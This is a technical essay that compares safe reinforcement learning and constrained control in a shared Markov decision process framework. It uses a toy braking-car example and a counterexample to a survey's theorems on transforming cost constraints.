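# Comparing safe reinforcement learning and constrained control in a shared Markov decision process framework

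## What do safe reinforcement learning and constrained control each try to guarantee?

Safe reinforcement learning and constrained control both study how machines can do a job well without doing harm. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more of it. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal that measures harm, and usually requires the agent to keep average harm under a limit. Control theory is the older engineering discipline of steering aircraft, robots or chemical plants using a mathematical model of how they behave. In control, a safety constraint is usually a set of states that the system must never enter.

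Researchers can write problems from both safe reinforcement learning and constrained control as Markov decision processes. The states, actions and laws of motion are easy to translate into this shared form, but the meaning of "safe" is much harder to translate.

### Markov decision processes and cost limits

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a), and a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

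In a simple example, a car is d cells from a wall and has a speed v of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the driver changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, keeping it between 0 and 3, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes when d falls below 0. The state (d, v) includes speed because a car two cells from the wall may be standing still or going at full speed. From (10, 2), accelerating leads to (7, 3), holding speed to (8, 2) and braking to (9, 1). The reward for each step is the number of cells the car covers, or zero if it crashes, which ends the episode.

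A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from a run is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under π. With γ = 0.9, a car that starts at (3, 3) and brakes at every step covers 2 cells, then 1, then stops, so the value is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. If the driver holds speed instead, the car covers 3 cells, arrives at (0, 3), and crashes on the next step whatever the driver does. The return is then 3, so holding speed scores slightly better than braking on reward alone, even though it leads to a crash.

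A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit on its expected total. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. The task is to maximise the expected return subject to

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ cost limit.

Recent work still starts from this definition, for example *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

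Suppose the car now incurs a cost of 1 on the step that crashes it. Braking from (3, 3) costs 0. Holding speed costs 0.9, because the crash comes one step later and the cost is discounted. If the cost limit is 0.09, the best policy is to hold speed with probability 0.1 and brake with probability 0.9. Its expected cost is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which meets the limit, and its expected return is 2.91, which is 0.01 more than always braking. This policy crashes the car in one episode out of ten, but it is a correct solution of the problem as posed. Such randomisation is typical. Kushwaha and colleagues recount Altman's result that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that does not change over time but may have to randomise.

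### Control systems

A control engineer would describe the same car by an equation, x′ = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, u is the input (the action), and w is a disturbance, such as wind, a worn motor, or an error in the model. The engineer adds constraints on the state, such as d ≥ 0, and on the input, such as a speed change of at most 1 per step.

This becomes an MDP once w is given a probability distribution, with independent draws from step to step. Then P(x′ | x, u) is the total probability of all disturbances w for which f(x, u, w) equals x′. If the brakes slip once in a hundred attempts and leave the speed unchanged, braking at (3, 3) leads to (1, 2) with probability 0.99 and to (0, 3) with probability 0.01. These two probabilities fully describe the brakes in that state for the MDP. Because the equation and the distribution of w determine the transition probabilities, *Safe Learning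 in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) treats the equation and the transition probabilities as equivalent descriptions. If w has no effect, the MDP is deterministic, and *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) writes its control problems in this form.

The conversion has two easily overlooked conditions. The values of w must be independent from one step to the next, and their distribution must be known. If one slip makes the next more likely, as on a patch of ice, then (d, v) is no longer enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next, and the modeller has to add the road surface to the state. Engineers often know only the range in which w lies, not how likely each value is, so assigning probabilities adds an assumption.

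Most terms in control have a direct equivalent in reinforcement learning. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists the pairs in a table, where control's x, u and function f correspond to reinforcement learning's s, a and transition probabilities. "Cost", however, has a different meaning in each field. In control it usually measures how badly the task is going, so it is the reward with its sign reversed, and the controller minimises it. In a CMDP it measures harm and appears in the constraint.

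### States that have failed and states that must fail

The failure set contains the states that the system must not enter. For the car, it is every state with d below 0. Failure can already be unavoidable from a state outside this set. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The safe set excludes such states. It is the largest set of states outside the failure set in which some policy can keep the system forever. Control theory calls it the maximal controlled-invariant set.

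For the car with reliable brakes, a line of arithmetic gives the safe set. Braking at every step is the best that the driver can do, because any other choice leaves a moving car both faster and closer to the wall. From speed v, full braking covers

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v − 1)/2

cells before the car stands still. The safe set is thus every state with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. A car at speed 3 needs three cells, a car at speed 2 needs one, and at speed 1 or 0 it needs none. The set also passes the "forever" test. Braking takes (d, v) to (d − (v − 1), v − 1), and if d was at least v(v − 1)/2, the new distance is at least (v − 1)(v − 2)/2, which is the requirement at the new speed. Once the car has stopped, the driver can leave it there.

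A driver at (3, 3) can still avoid the wall by braking, which takes the car through (1, 2) and (0, 1) to (0, 0). From (2, 3), the same braking leads to (0, 2) and then into the wall. The car at (2, 3) has not crashed yet, but a crash is unavoidable, as it is from (1, 3), (0, 3) and (0, 2).

Yang and colleagues study the continuous version of this problem, in which a vehicle can brake at up to 10 m/s² and the boundary of the safe set is d = v²/20, so at 20 m/s it needs 20 metres to stop. They tested a model predictive controller, which plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action of the plan and then plans again. When the controller checked only a few future steps for collisions, some vehicles that started inside the safe set still crashed, because the check did not reach as far as the stopping distance and the controller began to brake too late. When it checked ten steps of 0.1 seconds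 each, it avoided a crash from nearly every state in the safe set.

According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), robot navigation usually involves some states where the robot has not failed but can no longer avoid failing. The boundary between these states and the safe ones is rarely as easy to find as it is for the car. The computation needed to find the largest safe set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026).

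### The two promises side by side

Safe reinforcement learning typically guarantees the inequality above, meaning that the discounted cost, averaged over many runs, stays within the limit. Constrained control typically guarantees that x stays out of the failure set at every step, for every disturbance in a stated range. For the car at (3, 3) with reliable brakes and a cost limit of 0.09, a driver who holds speed one time in ten meets the first guarantee, but only a driver who always brakes meets the second.

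*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to CMDPs in safety-critical work mainly because a budget for expected cost can allow rare catastrophes in individual runs. The paper instead calls for the probability of failure to be exactly zero. A budget is a poor way to describe a collision, but it is the natural requirement for harms that add up and average out, such as wear, energy use and delay. I would therefore not read the objection as a case against cost limits in general.

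The strict guarantee is too demanding once the brakes can slip. A driver who brakes at every step from (3, 3) needs three successful attempts in a row, so the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. The model also allows any number of slips in a row, so from any moving state some sequence of disturbances ends in the wall, and only a parked car is safe against all of them. To get a useful guarantee, the engineer has to assume a limit on how the brakes can slip or accept a small probability of failure.

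Control theory accepts that probability through a chance constraint, which requires the system to avoid failure for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. The driver who always brakes from (3, 3) satisfies this constraint when δ is 5 percent. Hsu and colleagues consider such a limit suitable where uncertainty is high and the stakes are low, as for a robot vacuum cleaner. They prefer worst-case guarantees for driving, where the dangerous events are often improbable ones that a statistical assessment misses.

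Brunke and colleagues sort safety guarantees into three levels by strength. The strongest are hard constraints, which must always hold, followed by constraints that must hold with a given probability. The lowest level contains methods that only encourage safety, including the expected-cost limit of a CMDP. This ranking assumes that the model is right, so it does not show how often a machine will cause damage in practice. A hard guarantee that assumes perfect brakes is of little use on ice, while a cautious policy trained under a loose cost limit may never crash. Hsu and colleagues tie every guarantee to an operational design domain, the stated conditions (weather, terrain, the behaviour of others) under which it applies.

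The two branches also start from different knowledge. Control methods traditionally begin with a model f and some bound on what is unknown. Reinforcement learning generally begins without a model and collects data by acting, at first mostly at random, which makes training itself dangerous. Hsu and colleagues point out that if the only safety signal is a cost of 1 for a crash, the agent can learn about safety only by crashing. A policy that respects its cost limit at the end of training may have broken it many times during training, and a guarantee about the final policy does not cover those violations.

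### Two literatures and one word

Safe reinforcement learning and constrained control share mathematics that is older than the split between them. The American mathematician Richard Bellman systematically studied dynamic programming, a step-by-step method for solving sequential decision problems, in the 1950s, although the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* traces uses of the idea to the 1940s. Rufus Isaacs, who worked alongside Bellman at the RAND Corporation, pioneered the analysis of pursuit games there. In these games, one player tries to catch another. Control theorists later used the same analysis to ask whether a controller can avoid failure under the worst possible disturbance.

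Safe reinforcement learning developed decades later. Kushwaha and colleagues list a worst-case criterion from 1994, risk-sensitive criteria from 2002 and limits on the probability of failure from 2005. A 2015 survey by García and Fernández sorted the field by such criteria. The constrained approach, based on CMDPs, has since become the most common. Meanwhile, control researchers had adaptive control, which tunes a controller as it runs, robust control, which designs for a bounded range of disturbances, and model predictive control.

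Surveys began to connect safe reinforcement learning and constrained control as the volume of work grew. Brunke and colleagues estimated in 2021 that safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand within a few years, and complained that recent surveys covered either the control side or the learning side. They aimed to provide a common vocabulary. Hsu and colleagues had a similar motive two years later, because differences in terminology had led groups to reinvent ideas that others already had. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found seven common ways to write a safety constraint within reinforcement learning alone, and little analysis of how they relate.

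Papers also use the term "safe set" inconsistently. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety mechanisms for control systems, uses it much as Hsu and colleagues do, for states from which the controller can keep the system safe. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses it for states that currently satisfy the constraints.

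| Work | States that satisfy the constraint now | States from which a policy can satisfy it forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hsu and colleagues | constraint set | maximal safe set |
| *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* | constraint set | viability kernel |
| Yang and colleagues | constrained set | maximum feasible region |
| *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* | safe set | largest feasible set |
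| *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* | safe set | feasible set (for one given policy) |

The car at (2, 3) is in the "safe set" of the last two rows but outside that of the first. Other definitions of safety differ in substance. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects five. Under one of them, from Moldovan and Abbeel, an agent is safe if it can return to every state it has visited. The toy car has no reverse gear, so it is unsafe by that standard once it has moved.

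Two research groups could therefore each accurately call their driver for this car "safe", even if one driver crashes in a tenth of its runs from (3, 3) and the other never crashes. Writing both requirements over the same states, actions and transition probabilities lets us see how they differ by comparing the policies that each one permits.

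## When do two safety requirements define the same problem?

Two safety requirements define the same problem if they permit exactly the same policies, even if their formulas are very different. Wachi and colleagues compare requirements this way in their survey. They write each requirement as a constraint function f that assigns a number to every policy π, and the requirement permits a policy when f(π) ≤ 0. The agent then looks for the permitted policy with the highest expected return.

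For the car at (3, 3) with reliable brakes and a cost limit of 0.09, f(π) is the expected discounted cost of π minus 0.09. A policy that always holds speed has f(π) = 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81, so the requirement forbids it. The requirement permits a policy that always brakes, which has f(π) = −0.09, and one that holds speed one time in ten, which has f(π) = 0.

### Three relations between formulations

A formulation such as "expected total cost at most L" is a family of requirements, one for each choice of the limit L and the cost c. Wachi and colleagues define three relations between such families, always for the same MDP and the same set of policies. Below, Π(f) is the set of policies that a requirement f permits.

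- Formulation A is **transformable** into formulation B if, for every f in A, there is a g in B with Π(g) = Π(f).
- Formulation B is **identical or more general** than a group of formulations if every member of the group is transformable into B. The survey's name for this relation is generalizability.
- Formulation B is a **conservative approximation** of A if, for every f in A, there is a g in B for which Π(g) lies inside Π(f). Any policy that satisfies g then also satisfies f, but g may forbid policies that f permits.

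One safety requirement can be transformable into another without the reverse being true. For example, a rule that sets one speed limit for a whole road can be written as a rule whose limit varies along the road, by setting all the limits to the same value. A rule with varying limits cannot, in general, be written with a single limit.

Conservative approximation is a much weaker relation, because its definition doesn't limit what the approximation may forbid. For example, a rule that a car must stay parked is a conservative approximation of almost any rule against crashing. Even a slightly stricter rule can eliminate all of the reward. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) describes an agent that chooses between an action with no cost and no reward and an action with cost B and reward x. With a strict budget of B, the agent earns x. Lowering the budget slightly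 below B as a precaution leaves the agent with no reward.

Authors do not always say whether they have proved that two safety requirements are equivalent or only that one implies the other. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that meeting its limit on cumulative cost is sufficient for meeting a limit on the probability of failure, but that the two limits are not equivalent.

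### The seven formulations

In the table, an episode runs from step 0 to step T, and the sums and "every t" cover all these steps. The cost cₜ = c(sₜ, aₜ) lies between 0 and 1, F is the failure set, and 1(sₜ ∈ F) equals 1 when the state is in F and 0 otherwise. L is a single limit, while L₀, L₁, … are separate limits for each step. The table uses the survey's numbers.

| No. | Formulation | Requirement | Constraint function f(π) |
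| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Expected total cost | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ L | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] − L |
| 2 | Expected visits to the failure set | E[Σ γᵗ1(sₜ ∈ F)] ≤ L | E[Σ γᵗ1(sₜ ∈ F)] − L |
| 3 | Chance constraint | Pr(sₜ ∈ F for some t) ≤ L | Pr(sₜ ∈ F for some t) − L |
| 4 | Expected cost per step | E[cₜ] ≤ Lₜ for every t | maxₜ (E[cₜ] − Lₜ) |
| 5 | Almost-sure total cost | Pr(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ L) = 1 | 1 − Pr(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ L) |
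| 6 | Almost-sure cost per step, one limit | Pr(cₜ ≤ L) = 1 for every t | 1 − Πₜ Pr(cₜ ≤ L) |
| 7 | Almost-sure cost per step, changing limits | Pr(cₜ ≤ Lₜ) = 1 for every t | 1 − Πₜ Pr(cₜ ≤ Lₜ) |

(In the last two rows Πₜ means a product over all steps.)

The driver who holds speed one time in ten from (3, 3) crashes with probability 0.1. The crash happens on step 1, so the expected cost is 0.1 on that step and 0 on every other step. The almost-sure formulations depend only on the worst run that can occur, in which the cost on step 1 is 1 and the total cost is 0.9. This driver therefore meets an expected-total limit of 0.09 but breaks an almost-sure total limit of the same size. Wachi and colleagues expect the almost-sure formulations to give more safety and usually less reward.

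The list is not complete. The survey mentions limits on the variance of the return, which are useful in finance, and rules written in temporal logic or ordinary language, but does not include them.

### From a total limit to a limit on each step

Theorem 1 in the survey shows that a constraint on expected cost per step is at least as general as a constraint on expected total cost or on expected visits to the failure set. Theorem 3 shows a similar result for constraints that must hold almost surely. Limiting the cost per step, with limits that can change, is at least as general as limiting the total cost or using a single limit for every step.

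Parts of both theorems are immediate. Expected visits become an expected total cost if the designer charges 1 for every step in the failure set. One limit becomes a list of changing limits if every entry in the list is the same. The harder part is to turn a limit on a total into limits on single steps, and for this Wachi and colleagues use the remaining budget b:

b₀ = L, and bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − cₜ) / γ.

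The agent starts with the whole limit L as its budget. At each step, it subtracts the cost incurred and divides the remainder by γ, because a cost on the next step is discounted by a further factor of γ. Suppose that L = 1 and γ = 0.9. After a cost of 0.4 on step 0, the budget is 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67. After a further cost of 0.5 on step 1, it is about 0.19. Calculating the budget from the discounted total gives the same result. The total so far is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85, which leaves 0.15 of the limit, and dividing that by γ² = 0.81 gives about 0.19 for step 2.

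The total cost of a run stays within L exactly when cₜ ≤ bₜ on every step. If no step costs more than what is left, the budget never goes below zero. Conversely, costs are never negative, so a budget that has gone below zero cannot recover, and a run that ends within its limit must have been within it throughout. (As printed, the survey's lemma adds up the costs only to the step before t, which would leave the last step unchecked. Its proof uses the full sum.)

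The recurrence comes from *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), which traces the idea of carrying a safety constraint in the state to control work from 2005. The paper also relies on costs being non-negative. If costs can be negative, limiting the final total is a different requirement from limiting the running total at every moment. McMahan and Zhu model a car's fuel use as a cost and refuelling as a negative cost, so a car could have an acceptable total for the whole trip even if it ran out of fuel halfway. They call the stricter requirement, that the running total never exceed the budget, an anytime constraint.

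The survey's proofs follow quickly from the recurrence. For almost-sure total cost, the survey sets the limit on each step to the remaining budget, Lₜ = bₜ. For expected total cost, it takes expectations on both sides, which gives E[cₜ] ≤ E[bₜ], and sets Lₜ = E[bₜ].

The proofs depart from the definition here. In the table, L₀, L₁, … are parameters of the requirement, which the designer fixes before considering any policy. But the remaining budget bₜ depends on how much the agent has already used in a particular run, and its average E[bₜ] depends on the policy. A limit that changes with the policy being evaluated does not fit formulation 4 or 7 as the survey defines them.

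### A counterexample with two decisions

This might be a matter of wording, if some other choice of fixed limits did the job. A small example rules that out.

An agent passes through two states, one after the other. In each state it can spend, at a cost of 1, or save, at a cost of 0. The undiscounted total cost must not exceed 1. The agent may therefore spend in at most one of the two states, so the cost sequences (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) are allowed and (1, 1) is not.

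No pair of fixed limits L₀ and L₁ can reproduce this requirement, which permits (1, 0) and (0, 1) but forbids (1, 1). L₀ must be at least 1 to permit (1, 0), and L₁ must be at least 1 to permit (0, 1), but limits that high also permit (1, 1).

The theorem still fails with discounting. With γ = 0.9, the three spending patterns have total costs of 1, 0.9 and 1.9, so a limit of 1 still allows the first two and rules out the third. Choosing a new cost function, which the definition of transformability would allow, doesn't help either. The agent reaches the same second state whether or not it spent in the first, so a per-step rule must treat spending in the second state the same way in both cases. A rule that accepts spending in each state separately therefore also accepts spending in both.

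Expected costs lead to the same result. Let p be the probability that the agent spends in the first state and q the probability that it spends in the second. The expected-total limit permits every policy with p + q ≤ 1, and these policies fill a triangle when q is plotted against p. Fixed limits on the expected cost of each step permit p ≤ L₀ and q ≤ L₁, which is a rectangle, so they cannot permit exactly the same policies. The best rectangles that stay inside the triangle have L₀ + L₁ = 1, and they are a conservative approximation that covers at most half of its area.

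So only the immediate parts of Theorems 1 and 3 hold under the survey's own definition. A total limit is not transformable into fixed per-step limits.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The argument behind the theorems is still sound, but it proves something slightly different. The agent's choice must depend on how much budget is left, and the simplest way to allow this is to include the remaining budget in the state. In the example, this splits the second state into one with a budget of 1, where the agent may spend, and one with a budget of 0, where it must save. "Never spend with 0 left" is then a fixed rule about states and actions, and it permits exactly the same behavior as the total limit.

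The general construction uses (s, b) as the new state, with b updated by the recurrence. The new cost is 1 whenever the old cost c exceeds b and 0 otherwise, and it must be 0 on every step with probability one. This is formulation 6 with a single fixed limit. Including the budget in the state makes the changing limits of formulation 7 unnecessary. A similar construction repairs Theorem 1. There the new cost is c − b, shifted and rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, and the average of c − b must be at most 0 on every step.

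Policies over the larger state (s, b) can also react to past costs, unlike policies over s alone. McMahan and Zhu show how much this can affect reward in an example with one state and two steps. On the first step, the agent incurs a cost of B or 0, each with probability ½, regardless of its action. On the second step, it can earn x at a cost of B, or earn nothing at no cost. The total cost must not exceed B in any run. An agent that remembers the first cost can take the reward whenever that cost was 0, and earns x/2 on average. An agent without this memory must always decline the reward because it might already have used up the budget, so it earns 0.

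Tightening a limit on expected total cost is not a substitute for letting the agent remember the costs it has already incurred. With a limit of B, the agent in this example can take the reward half of the time without looking at the first cost, and then one run in four has a total cost of 2B. To prevent this, the designer has to lower the limit to B/2, and then the agent never takes the reward.

A total limit and its restatement are therefore the same problem only if the original also lets policies depend on the history of the run. McMahan and Zhu prove that under an anytime constraint, the only part of that history the agent needs is the total cost so far. Altman's result on randomised policies shows that under an expected-total limit, the agent does not need even that total.

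### How related papers handle the threshold

The survey's forerunner, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023), came closer to the correct result for almost-sure constraints. Its per-step threshold is "known at time h, but unknown before that", and the algorithm updates it during the run. The proof for almost-sure total cost explicitly adds the remaining budget as a state variable, which is the correct version of the result. For expected visits to the failure set, however, the paper defines both the cost and the threshold using averages under the policy, so it has the problem described above.

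The survey moved expected visits from the almost-sure group to the expected-cost group, where they fit better, but it also turned the run-time thresholds into a list of fixed parameters. In an earlier version, the summary was that the other common problems "can be transformed" into the two general ones. The later wording is "transformed or conservatively approximated", which covers the chance constraint, which the survey only approximates, but does not address the thresholds. The published conference version has the same lemmas and proofs.

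Newer papers avoid the problem by accounting for the remaining budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recomputes a limit for each action from the remaining budget and time. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) includes the remaining budget in the state and computes a safe set for every budget.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) unifies the formulations in another way, requiring only that a policy's cost be computable backwards from the last step. For an expected total, the cost from a state is the cost of the current action plus the probability-weighted average of the costs from the possible next states. For an almost-sure total, a maximum over the possible next states replaces the average. For an anytime constraint, the calculation also replaces any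 negative future cost with 0, so that a later reduction in cost, such as refuelling, cannot offset a violation now. The same recursive formula covers all three, with policies that may depend on the whole history. It does not cover chance constraints, for which even good approximate solutions are provably hard to compute. *Generalized constraint for probabilistic safe reinforcement learning* proposes a different general constraint, from which both the probabilistic and the cumulative formulations can be recovered.

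Researchers also restate problems in the opposite direction, turning per-step limits into a limit on a total. *MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robot hands under both kinds of limit. It adds the largest cost so far to the state and counts only the amount by which a new cost exceeds it. Over a run, these amounts add up to the largest single cost. A limit D on the expected cost of each step then becomes a limit D on the expected largest cost.

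Zhou and colleagues treat the restated limit as a representation of the original, but it is a conservative approximation. If the agent with two decisions spends with probability ½ in each state, its expected cost is 0.5 on each step. Its largest cost is 1 unless it saves both times, so the expected largest cost is 0.75. A limit of 0.5 therefore permits this policy in the original form but forbids it in the restated one.

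According to the same paper, the restated per-step limit also guarantees the discounted total limit if D is at most (1 − γ) times the total limit. In the experiments, γ is 0.998, the total limit is 35 and D is 1. D would have to be 0.07 or less to meet the condition, so neither limit makes the other redundant there. This fits the results on two of the tasks, where a version of the method that enforced only the total limit kept the total under control but generally broke the per-step limit more often than the full method did.

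### Four things a restatement may preserve

"Equivalent" can mean several things in this literature, and a restatement may keep some of them and lose others.

In the strictest sense, two safety requirements define the same problem if they permit the same policies. The best policy is then the same too, provided that the rewards are. But restating a requirement can also preserve the best policy while forbidding many others. For example, under an expected-total limit of 0.09, the best policy from (3, 3) is to hold speed one time in ten. If the designer turns this policy's expected costs into fixed per-step limits, 0.1 on step 1 and 0 otherwise, it is still the best. But the new limits forbid a driver who brakes twice and then, at (0, 1), fails to brake one time in ten. This driver has a one-in-ten chance of crashing on step 2, where the new limit is 0. The expected discounted cost is 0.081,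 which the total limit allows.

This works for any limit on expected total cost if each step's limit is set to the best policy's expected cost on that step, but whoever sets the limits must already know the best policy. For almost-sure limits, even knowing the best policy may not be enough. In McMahan and Zhu's example, a fixed limit on the second step either prevents the agent from ever taking the reward or lets the agent take it after the budget is used up.

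A constraint function applies to a single policy, not to the training that produced it, so it doesn't determine when safety must hold. Wachi and colleagues record whether each algorithm they list guarantees safety during training or only after convergence. One of the 18 algorithms for expected total cost that learn by acting in the environment guarantees safety during training, compared with nine of the 10 for almost-sure cost per step. That guarantee comes from the algorithm and its assumptions, not from the per-step formulation. Almost-sure total cost is the same problem as almost-sure cost per step once the budget is included in the state, yet both algorithms listed for almost-sure total cost guarantee safety only after convergence.

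*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) evaluates safe reinforcement learning on simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met their constraints in training frequently violated safety requirements on patients not included in training. The definitions above do not cover this case, because they compare requirements only within one MDP and a new patient has different transition probabilities.

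The information a method needs can also change. Wachi and colleagues consider per-step constraints easier to handle than cumulative ones, while Kushwaha and colleagues call them significantly harder. Both views are defensible. A per-step limit is easier to check because the agent can compare a single cost with the limit, without predicting the total for the rest of the run. But it is harder to satisfy because it must hold at every step, whatever happens by chance.

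Checking only the current step is also not enough to stay safe. For the car at (3, 3) with a budget of 0, holding speed has zero cost on this step and passes the check, but it makes a crash unavoidable. The limit applies to all steps, so it forbids this policy, but an agent that checks one step at a time detects the problem only when it can no longer avoid the crash. McMahan and Zhu note that such a check is enough when an action with zero cost is always available, as it is for the agent with two decisions.

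Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues deal with this by making assumptions. Their method needs an estimate of each action's cost with a reliable error bound, and a best policy that stays below the threshold by some margin. It also needs an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state whenever no action is known to be safe. They list the emergency stop as a major limitation because in many applications it means calling in a human. For the car, the emergency stop would have to work at (0, 3), where the brakes no longer help.

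## Does a limit on average cost keep failures rare?

A limit on expected total cost keeps failures rare if every failure costs at least 1, the limit is well below 1, and late costs count as much as early ones. Experiments in safe reinforcement learning often use a much higher limit. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, a violating step usually costs 1, and the limit on the expected total is 25.

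A policy can meet this limit with 25 violating steps in every episode. It can also meet it with violations at all 1,000 steps of one episode in forty and none in the rest, because 1,000 / 40 = 25. The limit does not distinguish between these two policies. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, call this the main deficiency of expected costs, since a car has to keep its distance at every moment and not just on average.

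Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and compared the mean cost over all episodes with the mean over the worst tenth. On one navigation task, the algorithm CPO (constrained policy optimization) had a mean cost of 19, which is within the limit, but its worst tenth averaged 139. Its return was only 2.9, while three other algorithms earned about 25. The other eight combinations of algorithm and task had mean costs between 47 and 87, which are over the limit, so their bad episodes are weak evidence against expected-cost limits.

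### From an expected count to a probability

An expected count can still guarantee a small failure probability if the limit is low enough. Let Aₜ be the event that the system is in the failure set at step t, and let N be the number of steps it spends there. Then

Pr(A₀ or A₁ or … or A_T) ≤ Pr(A₀) + Pr(A₁) + … + Pr(A_T) = E[N].

The inequality is the union bound (Boole's inequality). It holds because the sum counts a run once for every step it spends in the failure set, while the left side counts it at most once. The equality holds because the probability of an event is the expected value of its indicator, and expectation is linear. So if E[N] is at most δ, the failure probability is too. Wachi and colleagues use this argument to prove that an undiscounted limit on expected visits is a conservative approximation of a chance constraint.

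The approximation can be very conservative. Suppose a robot has a 2 percent chance of entering an unsafe region and stays there for ten steps if it enters. Its failure probability is 0.02, but its expected count is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. This policy satisfies a chance constraint of 5 percent but violates a limit of 0.05 on the expected count. For the braking car, the two quantities are equal because a crash ends the episode, so the car can spend at most one step in the failure set.

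Control engineers also use the union bound to divide a chance constraint among the steps of a plan. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) gives each constraint its own permitted risk and requires these risks to sum to no more than the total. This makes the calculation easier, but the bound has the same slack. The robot above has a 2 percent failure probability on each of ten steps, so it needs a total allowance of 20 percent, however the engineer divides it.

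When the limit is 1 or more, the union bound gives no protection, since a probability can never exceed 1 anyway.

### Charging only for the first failure

The slack disappears if the cost is 1 when the system first enters the failure set and 0 at all other times. The cost then depends on whether the system has already failed, so the state must include a flag that records this.

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) uses a flag ξₜ that is 1 until the first failure and 0 from then on. The cost at step t is ξₜ₋₁ − ξₜ, which equals 1 only on the step where the flag changes. For a run that starts outside the failure set, these costs add up to 1 if it ever fails and 0 if it does not, so the expected total equals the failure probability. For the robot that stays ten steps, this is 0.02. *Safe Reinforcement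 Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) achieves the same with two extra states. An agent that fails passes through the first, which has a cost of 1, and then stays forever in the second, which has a cost of 0.

A chance constraint is therefore a CMDP constraint once the state includes the flag, and it is open to the same objection as other cost limits that allow rare disasters. Even with reliable brakes, a chance constraint of 10 percent lets the driver at (3, 3) deliberately hold speed and crash one time in ten for a slightly higher return.

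*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports such behavior in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 while using little energy. Under the usual chance constraint, the robot sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. Schmid and colleagues changed the objective to count only the energy used in successful runs, and average energy use in those runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7. With the same change, the driver in the car example would always brake, because runs that crash would earn nothing.

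A chance constraint may be impossible to satisfy over an unlimited time. If the risk of failure is 0.1 percent at every step, the probability of failing within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and failure is eventually certain. Cordiano and colleagues show that the probability of a first failure at step t has to shrink fast enough for its sum over all steps to stay below the limit. The braking car meets this condition because it is in no danger once parked. For systems that can never reach such a safe state, Lin and colleagues propose making the probability of surviving n steps shrink as slowly as possible as n grows.

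### What discounting hides

The expected first-entry cost equals the failure probability only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen at step 300 has an expected cost of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. That cost meets a limit of 0.05, although every run fails.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) relates discounting to a run of random length, which helps to interpret this number. Suppose the run has a 1 percent chance of ending after every step. It then lasts 100 steps on average and reaches step 300 with probability 0.049. The discounted first-entry cost is the probability that the system fails before such a run ends. This measure is sensible if the machine really could be switched off at any time, but not if it has to work for 1,000 steps.

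A designer can compensate by lowering the limit. Paternain and colleagues prove that the failure probability up to step T is at most δ if the discounted expected number of unsafe steps is at most γᵀδ. For δ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and T = 300, the limit has to be about 0.0025. This limit forces the probability of early failures to be about twenty times smaller than the designer requires, and it guarantees nothing after step 300.

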